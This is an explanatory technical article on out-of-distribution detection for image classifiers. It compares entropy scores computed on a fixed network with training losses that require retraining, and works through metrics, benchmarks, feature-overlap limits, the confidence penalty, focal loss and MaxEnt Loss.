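# Out-of-distribution detection with entropy: retraining a network compared with scoring a fixed one

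## Out-of-distribution inputs and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one class on a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data, so that the surrounding system can reject them or hand them to a person. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). The task matters wherever a wrong label has consequences and nobody controls which images the classifier receives. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, mention a car that drives into an unexpected emergency scene and a food-sorting line that receives foreign, possibly allergenic, material.

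A network trained to tell ten animals apart has no output for "none of these". If it is shown a lorry, it must still divide its probability among the ten animals, and it may well put 99% on elephant. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the field, uses a similar example, a car among animals, to illustrate its definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). Under this definition, a distribution is OOD when nearly all of its mass lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none.

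Ordinary training does not teach a network to be uncertain about out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if it has the features that distinguish them.

### Logits, softmax and overconfidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

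pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p(y) for one labelled image, where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is zero only when p(y) is exactly 1, which finite logits cannot produce, so training can always lower the loss further.

If a network gives the correct class of an animal photograph a logit of 2 and the other nine classes a logit of 0, it already classifies the photograph correctly, assigning the correct class a probability of 0.45 for a loss of 0.80. Doubling every logit raises the probability to 0.86 and lowers the loss to 0.15. Multiplying the original logits by five gives a probability of 0.9996 and a loss of 0.0004. Training can therefore lower the loss simply by making the logits larger, even though the order of the classes, and so the accuracy, stays the same.

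Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, described this effect in networks that already classified almost all their training images correctly. In one run, they trained a 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes. Its test error dropped from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting the loss and its probabilities were getting worse.

A theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) helps explain this pattern. It covers linear classifiers trained on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. No finite weights minimise the loss on such data. Under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges. The proof extends to several classes but only to a restricted case of deep networks, so it is only a guide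 to how a real image classifier behaves.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the size of its logits during training. The logits grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which the network had never trained on. Both kinds of image pass through the same weights. In one pair of examples, the familiar and unfamiliar images each received a confidence of 1.0, so a detector could not distinguish them by confidence.

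### Entropy and its relatives

Shannon entropy puts one number on how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a classifier's output for one input is called the predictive entropy, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A uniform prediction over ten animals, 0.1 for each, has entropy ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten classes. A prediction of 0.99 for elephant, with the remaining 0.01 split equally among the other nine, has entropy 0.08 nats. A detector that flags high entropy will therefore catch the lorry if the network spreads its probability across the animals, but not if it puts nearly all of it on elephant.

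Cross-entropy compares two distributions, a target q and a prediction p:

H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

When q puts everything on the correct label, the sum collapses to the −ln p(y) of the previous section. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that the target's own entropy does not account for:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) = H(q, p) − H(q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they coincide. If u is the uniform distribution over K classes, then KL(p ‖ u) = ln K − H(p), so raising the entropy of a prediction is the same as pulling it towards uniform. The order of the arguments matters. For the elephant prediction above, KL(p ‖ u) is 2.22 and KL(u ‖ p) is 3.82, because the second form gives much more weight to the nine near-zero probabilities. Two training losses that both push predictions towards uniform can therefore differ considerably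 in strength.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty left about one variable when another is known:

H(X | Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y)

Suppose the ten animals are equally likely and consist of six mammals and four birds. Before any hint, the uncertainty about the species is 2.30 nats. The hint "mammal or bird" removes 0.67 nats, which leaves 1.63. *EOOD* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same subtraction inside a network, where the feature maps before a block of layers replace the species and the feature maps after it replace the hint.

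### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Here a higher score means the input is more like the training data, so the detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest as OOD. A common choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which can be set without any OOD examples.

Ten invented scores are enough to work out the two usual measures.

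| Image | Source | Score | OOD images with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 0.98 | 5 |
| Horse | ID | 0.95 | 5 |
| Lorry | OOD | 0.93 | |
| Cat | ID | 0.91 | 4 |
| Sheep | ID | 0.84 | 4 |
| Bus | OOD | 0.70 | |
| Frog | ID | 0.62 | 3 |
| Chair | OOD | 0.55 | |
| House | OOD | 0.40 | |
| Handwritten digit | OOD | 0.31 | |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The last column adds up to 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

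FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to give a 95% true positive rate. With only five animals, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold is the frog's score of 0.62. The lorry and the bus also pass this threshold, so two of the five OOD images are accepted and FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few hardest ID images. If the frog had scored 0.50, the detector would also have accepted the chair as ID, raising FPR95 to 60% but lowering AUROC only from 84% to 80%.

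Papers differ in which inputs they count as positive when computing FPR95. Wei and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the ten scores in the table, catching every OOD image requires a threshold above 0.93, which wrongly flags the cat, the sheep and the frog. FPR95 is then 60% instead of 40% for the same detector and data. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention. AUROC is the same under both.

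Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers of ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With ID as the positive class, scores computed from the logits, including predictive entropy, had an average FPR95 above 60%, meaning that most OOD images were accepted as ID.

Neither measure accounts for how often OOD inputs occur, and nobody knows that rate before deployment. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has the 40% FPR95 from the example. It flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

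### Detection, robustness and calibration

The lorry is a case of semantic shift. Its class is not on the list, so any answer the classifier gives will be wrong, and the system should decline to answer. A blurred photograph of a dog is a case of covariate shift, because the appearance has changed but the class has not. "Dog" is still correct, and one would usually prefer that the system give that answer rather than decline.

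A detector that flags every change of appearance can score misleadingly well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is excellent, but it is of little use to the hospital with the new scanner. Li and colleagues add that designers build image networks, and choose their training augmentations, so that predictions stay the same under such changes. Using those predictions to detect covariate shift therefore works against the networks' design.

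Zhang and colleagues treat covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution (ID). Their full-spectrum detection test adds corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet images to the ID side, and detectors must accept these while still rejecting new classes. All the current methods they tested performed markedly worse on this than on the standard test.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

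Some papers treat detection as part of calibration. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) holds that a well-calibrated model should also show low confidence on classes absent from its training data. This is a reasonable goal, but it does not follow from calibration on ID data, and a softmax classifier cannot fully achieve it. If lorries are not among a classifier's ten classes, every label it gives a lorry is wrong, so calibration on lorries would require a confidence of 0. The largest of ten probabilities that sum to 1 is always at least 0.1.

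A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on animal photographs and still be a poor detector of other inputs. Suppose the animal classifier labels 1,000 animal photographs. On 500 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 475 right; on the other 500 its confidence is 0.65 and it gets 325 right. Its calibration error is therefore zero. Suppose it then labels 100 photographs of lorries as elephants, each with confidence 0.95. If confidence is the detection score, every lorry ties with the first 500 animals and scores higher than the other 500. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 25%, well below chance, and FPR95 is 100%. A badly calibrated classifier can also be a perfect detector. One that gives every animal a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time is badly overconfident, but if it gives every lorry 0.90, any threshold between the two values separates lorries from animals without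 error.

Real photographs also show that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about whether the input is ID. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one class, so a network's prediction should be uncertain even though the pictures are ID. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separate these pictures from images of unknown classes, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

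Larger comparisons mostly support this. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested the common belief that calibrated models do well on OOD data. Measures of robustness correlated with calibration error among the 1,000 most accurate designs in their search space, but once they included less accurate designs, AUROC on OOD data did not. One of their two OOD sets was CIFAR-10 with added noise, which is covariate shift, so this test mixes the tasks somewhat. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a training penalty for miscalibration improved calibration on ID data but did not improve detection. In *VOLTA* (2026), two methods distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than the paper's own method but were considerably worse calibrated.

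Temperature scaling offers a cleaner comparison because it leaves the network unchanged. It divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out ID data, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective at repairing calibration. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of the simplest confidence score from 88.03% to 88.09% on CIFAR-10 against similar-looking OOD images. The largest gain in their ImageNet-1K tests was 2.3 points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, even after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model it examined.

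### The usual test datasets

Benchmarks pair one ID dataset with several others whose classes do not overlap with its own. These other datasets are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they clearly differ from them. The groupings in *OpenOOD v1.5* are now the common reference, and *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) still uses them.

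| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so image style gives a detector little information and it has to respond to the unfamiliar class. The boundary between near and far is less principled for ImageNet, because with 1,000 varied classes it is hard to say what counts as similar. Zhang and colleagues drew it according to which sets existing detectors performed poorly on. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) classifies iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, whereas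 Zhang and colleagues treat them as far. Far sets are not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, the simplest confidence score has an AUROC of 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far ones.

Zhang and colleagues dropped two once-popular sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. Yang and colleagues included both sets in their CIFAR results, and Wei and colleagues included resized LSUN in theirs, so the averages in these older papers are not directly comparable with OpenOOD figures.

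The detectors evaluated on these datasets are either retraining methods or post-hoc methods. Retraining methods train the network's weights, from scratch or by fine-tuning saved ones, so that ID and OOD inputs receive more distinct scores. Post-hoc methods keep a trained classifier's weights fixed and compute a score from its outputs or internal activity. The simplest such score is the highest softmax probability.

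## Why some detectors need retraining

A detector can use entropy as a score or as part of a training loss, and only the loss requires retraining. Predictive entropy works as a score for any trained classifier because it depends only on the output probabilities.

A loss function plays no part in that computation. It acts only during training, where each step moves the weights w a little in the direction that lowers the loss L:

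w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network's output depends only on them and the image.

Suppose a developer adds an entropy term to the loss of a trained classifier without retraining it. The loss for one labelled image is then −ln p(y) − λH(p), where λ sets the strength of the entropy term. If an elephant photograph gets the earlier prediction, with 0.99 for elephant and an entropy of 0.08 nats, setting λ = 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.010 to −0.006, but the network still outputs 0.99.

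The output changes only if training resumes. The cross-entropy contributes −0.010 to the derivative of the loss with respect to the elephant logit, and the entropy term contributes +0.013. The sum is positive, so further training would lower that logit and therefore the confidence.

Yang and colleagues contrast EOOD, which computes entropy on a fixed network, with MaxEnt Loss and Learning by Erasing, two earlier uses of entropy that they list as requiring retraining. "Retraining" can mean several things, each of which places different demands on whoever runs the classifier.

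### Five arrangements

Adding a new in-distribution (ID) class requires training the classifier to recognise it and then setting a new detection threshold. Every arrangement below requires both steps, so the last column lists only the additional work for the detector.

| Arrangement | Trained part | Data | Extra work when the ID classes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier from scratch | All its weights, from random starting values | Labelled ID images, sometimes with surrogate outliers | Use the detection loss again in the new training run |
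| Fine-tuning the classifier | Some or all of its saved weights | Labelled ID images, sometimes with surrogate outliers | Repeat the fine-tuning on the updated classifier |
| An auxiliary network for each ID dataset | A second network | ID images, often without labels | Train the second network again |
| An auxiliary network trained once and reused | A second network, before anyone chooses the ID dataset | A broad collection of images | Refit any ID statistics that the score uses |
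| Statistics or settings on a frozen classifier | No weights | ID images, sometimes with altered copies | Refit the statistics or settings |

*Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (Macêdo, 2022) gives an example of training from scratch, in which the developer replaces the usual loss and computes a quick score after training. This adds little work if the network has to be trained anyway, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep an existing classifier. Fine-tuning starts from the saved weights. Both methods change the classifier, so the developer needs to check its accuracy again. If the training data include surrogate outliers, the developer must also remove any that show a newly added class. Otherwise, the network would be trained to give both confident and uncertain predictions for the same kind of image.

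An auxiliary network does not change the classifier's predictions. Some auxiliary networks are trained for each dataset, typically a deep generative model trained on the in-distribution images. Learning by Erasing uses a generative model that can transfer between datasets.

Some scores for a frozen classifier, such as predictive entropy, need no fitting beyond the threshold. Others also need statistics about the classifier's features. Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the features.

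These statistics go out of date when the classifier changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-100 into batches of classes, updated a network after each batch and treated the classes still to come as OOD. With ten batches, simple output scores, including entropy, were the most reliable, while Mahalanobis distance did substantially worse in almost all settings. After each update, the researchers fitted statistics for the new classes but did not recompute those for the old ones, even though the network's features had changed. This may explain some of the gap, but recomputing the old statistics would require keeping the old images.

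Keeping the old images also helps the classifier. Gupta and colleagues trained a network on all the data seen so far, and it reached about 70% accuracy, roughly 25 points above the best method that learned mainly from the newest batch.

Removing a class can be much easier. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Balachandran (2026) took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and treated some of their training classes as OOD. While the detectors' statistics still included those classes, the better of two feature-distance scores had an AUROC between 25% and 78%, depending on the class and network. Refitting the statistics without those classes raised the range to 81–100% without changing any weights. But these networks had already learned to recognise the removed classes, so a class they had never seen could be harder to detect.

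The method in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) falls between retraining a network and scoring a fixed one. It keeps a trained network's weights as averages and trains a spread around each one, using only ID data. The loss favours a wide spread, meaning high entropy of the weights, as long as predictions on the training data stay accurate. To classify an input, the method draws several sets of weights and measures how much the predictions disagree.

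For linear regression, the best spread for a weight is provably √λ/a, where a is the typical size of the signal it multiplies. With λ = 0.01, a weight on a signal of size 1 gets a spread of 0.1, and a weight on a signal of size 0.01 gets a spread of 10. If an unfamiliar input raises the weak signal to 1, that weight alone scatters the predictions with a standard deviation of 10. The developer can keep the saved weights, but has to train one new number for each of them and retrain those numbers when the ID classes change.

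### What fixed features cannot separate

The main argument for retraining is that a trained network may have lost the information a detector needs. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the network computes the logits from these features alone. If images of a dog and a cat have identical features, they get the same logits, entropy and any other score computed from those features.

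Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

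The overlap between the ID and OOD features sets a general limit on detection. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the ID and OOD features have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap.

Take any score computed from the features and any threshold. The detector accepts inputs whose features fall in some set. Let a be the share of ID inputs in that set and b the share of OOD inputs. By the definition of d, a − b is at most d, so

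b ≥ a − d

FPR95 is the value of b when a is at least 0.95. It therefore cannot be lower than 0.95 − d.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a against b as the threshold moves. Since a is at most b + d and also at most 1, the curve must stay under a line that starts at height d, rises to 1 at b = 1 − d and then runs flat. The area under the rising part is (1 − d)(1 + d)/2, and the area under the flat part is d. Adding them gives

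AUROC ≤ (1 − d²)/2 + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2

For d = 0.5, AUROC cannot exceed 87.5% and FPR95 cannot fall below 45%. A detector can reach both limits when half of the ID inputs have features that no OOD input shares, half of the OOD inputs have features that no ID input shares, and the remaining halves are indistinguishable. A quarter of random ID–OOD pairs then come entirely from the indistinguishable halves, and the score orders only half of these correctly. It orders the other three quarters correctly, so the AUROC is 75% + 12.5% = 87.5%. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector must accept 90% of the indistinguishable ones. It therefore also accepts 90% of the indistinguishable OOD inputs, which is 45% of all OOD inputs.

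No formula applied to the features can raise d. The logits are a function of the features and the entropy is a function of the logits, so each step can merge more inputs but cannot separate inputs that are already merged. Retraining can raise d because it changes the features.

A real detector may perform far worse than the limit. Suppose dogs had exactly the same features as cats in the three-class network, with equal numbers of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Two thirds of the ID inputs would then be vehicles whose features no dog shares, so d would be 2/3, and the formulas would give limits of 94% for AUROC and 28% for FPR95. The best possible score would rank every vehicle above every cat and dog, but could only guess between cats and dogs. It would have an AUROC of only 83% and an FPR95 of 85%. Even this score requires knowing that the OOD inputs will look like cats, which a developer with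 only ID data does not know.

### Earlier layers and new training data

The limit applies only to the layer used to compute the score. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so d at an earlier layer is at least as large as at a later one. Information about dogs that is missing from the last layer may still be available in an earlier layer, without retraining.

A failure at the last layer does not prove that a network needs retraining, because combining several layers of the same network can improve detection. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested this in a zero-shot setting, where the network receives class names instead of labelled training images. The best single layer gave only small, inconsistent gains over the last layer. Combining several layers did better, and consistently lowered the false positive rate for versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images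 with captions. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) also combines layers of a frozen network, comparing each input with the average features of every ID class at several depths.

Retraining is also limited by the data used. Training the three-class network again on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, even with an entropy term, gives it no examples of how dogs differ from cats. It might still learn the difference, but the loss doesn't directly require it to.

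Adding OOD examples to training helps most when they resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with an extra "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

They saw a similar effect in much larger networks. Their near-OOD test set, ImageNet-OOD, takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains classes absent from ImageNet-1K. Some networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, including the kinds of objects in this test, before learning the 1,000 ID classes. These networks had much higher AUROC on the test, with little difference in ID accuracy.

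### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make a broader objection that applies to both retrained and post-hoc detectors. Feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one in-distribution label over the others. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. The conference version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), directs the objection in its title at supervised classifiers instead of detection methods in general.

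Researchers separated two causes of failure for feature distances, one of which is that the features of ID and OOD images have merged. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, which no real detector would have. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, a shortfall they call irreducible.

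The other cause is that irrelevant differences obscure useful ones. Using OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer could not choose them in advance.

Scores based on the logits did no better than chance at detecting striped textures, because the networks were as confident about these as about ordinary ID images. The scores also did poorly on text. For a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate, they had an FPR95 of at least 95% on sentence pairs from a different dataset, which was built from image captions.

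These experiments are strong evidence that existing scores miss many OOD inputs, but they do not justify the word "irreducible". A linear classifier's error does not measure d, because the classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. A low AUROC from Mahalanobis distance does not measure it either, since another score on the same features might do better.

A preprint by Balachandran gives more evidence that detectors leave useful information unused. Across 19 settings covering images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC of 87–100%. Detectors fitted only to ID data usually did worse, by 2 to 10 points in most near-OOD tests. In the hardest test, where the OOD inputs were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the scores were 88% for the classifier and 60% for detectors fitted only to ID data. The classifier used 77 summary numbers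 per input, and in one test Mahalanobis distance on the network's full features beat it, 94% to 92%, so its score was not a true upper limit here either.

Retraining does not automatically close this kind of gap. If the features already distinguish the OOD inputs, the detector lacks information about which differences matter. That information has to come from examples or from a good guess about what inputs it will receive.

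The objection is less convincing against methods that measure disagreement among networks that all fit the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement disappears as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. They demonstrate this with a single linear layer on fixed features, where enough data determine the weights. de Mathelin and colleagues had already argued that many deep networks can agree on the training distribution and still disagree outside it, even with unlimited ID data. It is hard, however, to find networks that disagree on the inputs that matter.

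A score can also be useful without measuring the probability that an input is OOD. In Balachandran's test of CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.9%. It measures how unusual an input's features are, which was enough to detect the house numbers because their features were unusual.

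## Training for high entropy without outlier data

A developer who has only in-distribution (ID) images can still train a classifier to be less confident by changing the loss function. Several of these losses are based on the same idea from statistical physics.

### The principle of maximum entropy

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that, when information is incomplete, one should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. *MEMe* (2019) describes this as choosing the flattest distribution that satisfies the constraints. Any other choice would favour some outcomes without support from the information.

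The information usually consists of averages. In a tutorial, Coughlan (2010) requires the average of some quantity under the chosen distribution to match its average in the data. Siegel (2022), in *Computational constrained optimization 1*, asks what probability each face of a six-sided die should have if the average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5.

Let vₖ be the number on face k and μ the known average. The task is to maximise H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ while keeping Σₖ pₖ = 1 and Σₖ vₖpₖ = μ. The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts each constraint from the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called its multiplier:

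J = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ − α(Σₖ pₖ − 1) − λ(Σₖ vₖpₖ − μ)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every pₖ is zero:

−ln pₖ − 1 − α − λvₖ = 0

Solving for pₖ gives exp(−1 − α) · exp(−λvₖ). The first factor is the same for every face, and it must make the probabilities sum to 1, so

pₖ = exp(−λvₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−λvⱼ)

This is the Gibbs distribution, a softmax with logits −λvₖ. The required average determines λ, the only remaining unknown.

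The Newton–Raphson method finds λ numerically. Raising λ lowers the mean at a rate equal to the variance, so each step is

λ ← λ + (mean − μ) / variance

At λ = 0 the die is fair, with a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92. The first step gives λ = −0.343 and a mean of 4.43, and the second gives λ = −0.371, which is correct to three decimals. At this value, the probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six, and the entropy is 1.61 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints* (2022) also starts from the uniform distribution and notes that the method converges quickly to the unique solution.

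If the average roll had been 3.5, λ would have stayed at 0 and the answer would have been a fair die, because a constraint that the uniform distribution already satisfies doesn't change the solution.

Maximising entropy keeps the solution as close as possible to uniform, but the starting point can be another distribution. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) starts from a trained generative model, and the solution again multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential factor.

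### The confidence penalty

Pereyra and colleagues brought this idea into classifier training in 2017 with the confidence penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the cross-entropy:

L = −ln p(y) − βH(p)

This is the loss from the earlier elephant example, with β for the strength of the entropy term.

Cross-entropy alone always falls when the logits grow, but the confidence penalty stops this at a finite size. Suppose the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, and let z be the gap between the correct logit and each of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to p(y) is −1/p(y) + βz, which is zero when

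p(y) · z = 1/β

For ten classes and β = 0.2, the solution is a gap of 5.24 and a confidence of 0.954. The confidence on the elephant photograph would therefore fall from 0.99 to 0.954 if training continued on that photograph alone. With β = 0.1, the gap is 10.0 and the confidence 0.9996, so the penalty changes the probabilities very little but still limits the logits. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, say that β = 0.1 works well across tasks.

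Label smoothing has a similar effect because it spreads a small share of the target probability evenly over all classes. If that share is 5% and there are ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.955, and training moves the predicted probability toward that value. Apart from constants and a slight reweighting of the cross-entropy, label smoothing adds KL(u ‖ p) to the loss, where u is the uniform distribution and p is the network's prediction, whereas the confidence penalty adds KL(p ‖ u).

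Both losses apply only to training images. The logits for a lorry may shrink too, because they come from the same weights. But detection depends on the lorry getting higher entropy than the elephants, and neither loss requires that.

### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class:

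F = −(1 − p(y))^γ ln p(y)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence. They showed that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

where p stands for p(y). The factor works out as follows for three levels of confidence in the correct class.

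| p(y) | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.000004 |

With γ = 3, an image that the network already classifies with a confidence of 0.99 hardly affects training, while a badly misclassified image affects it slightly more than it would under cross-entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues connect focal loss to entropy through a bound. For γ ≥ 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − pₖ)^γ ≥ 1 − γpₖ. If q is the target distribution, then

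F = −Σₖ qₖ(1 − pₖ)^γ ln pₖ ≥ −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ + γ Σₖ qₖpₖ ln pₖ

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which is at least KL(q ‖ p). The second is at least −γH(p), because no qₖ is greater than 1. Therefore

F ≥ KL(q ‖ p) − γH(p)

*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) concludes from this bound that minimising focal loss also increases the entropy of the predictions. *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (2024) likewise interprets training with focal loss as maximising entropy under a constraint.

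The bound alone does not support that conclusion. For the elephant prediction with a confidence of 0.99 and γ = 1, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the right-hand side is −0.068. With γ = 1 and ten classes, the right-hand side is lowest at a confidence of 0.48, while the focal loss is lowest at a confidence of 1, where the entropy is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, when the label names a single class, minimising focal loss still leads to a prediction that assigns all the probability to that class. Focal loss therefore weakens the pressure to raise confidence on a correctly labelled training image but, unlike the confidence penalty, never rewards lowering it.

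Focal loss changes the optimal prediction when identical inputs can have different labels. Suppose 90% of a set of indistinguishable images are labelled cat and 10% are labelled dog. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.90, but focal loss with γ = 1 is lowest at 0.77. Cat is still the more probable class, and *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) cites a proof that focal loss preserves the order of the classes in general. Focal loss can therefore make a network underconfident without changing which class it predicts.

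The experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues fit the idea of weaker pressure. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with three settings of focal loss. Late in the cross-entropy run, the average loss on test images rose, entirely because of misclassified images, on which the network was becoming more confident. Focal loss made this rise much smaller and left the last layer with smaller weights at the end of training. It also gave slightly higher entropy on misclassified images throughout training.

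They also report that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, their method was better at detecting images of house numbers and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The corrupted images are a case of covariate shift, so only the house numbers test detection of unfamiliar classes.

### MaxEnt Loss

Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024), in *MaxEnt Loss*, add Jaynes's constraints to focal loss. They reason that we can't know in advance how the inputs will change, but we can measure how common each class is in the training data. As images become less recognisable, predictions should move towards those frequencies.

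Their starting point is a stronger claim than the bound. For γ = 1 they write focal loss as an equality:

F = −Σₖ ln pₖ − H(p)

They call the first part the cross-entropy loss. The algebra is correct for the formula they expand, but that formula contains no label, so the sum gives every class equal weight. As written, the sum is lowest when every prediction is uniform. Putting the label back gives −ln p(y) + p(y) ln p(y), which is cross-entropy minus the correct class's term of the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues had already noted that focal loss involves only this term when the label is a single class. The omission is probably a slip of notation, since Neo (2024) includes the label in a short follow-up on graph neural networks, also titled *MaxEnt Loss*.

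To write constraints on averages, Neo and colleagues number the classes and treat the numbers as values. Let vₖ be the number of class k, m the average class number in the training set and c the number of the correct class for one image. The version with a mean constraint is

L = F + λ[(Σₖ vₖpₖ − m) + (Σₖ vₖpₖ − c)]

The first term in the square brackets, the global constraint, is the same for every image. The second, the local constraint, compares the average class number under the prediction with the label. For ten equally common classes numbered 0 to 9, m is 4.5. If elephant is class 7, c is 7 for every elephant photograph. A second version of the loss replaces each class number with its square, and a third constrains both the mean and the variance, with a separate multiplier for each.

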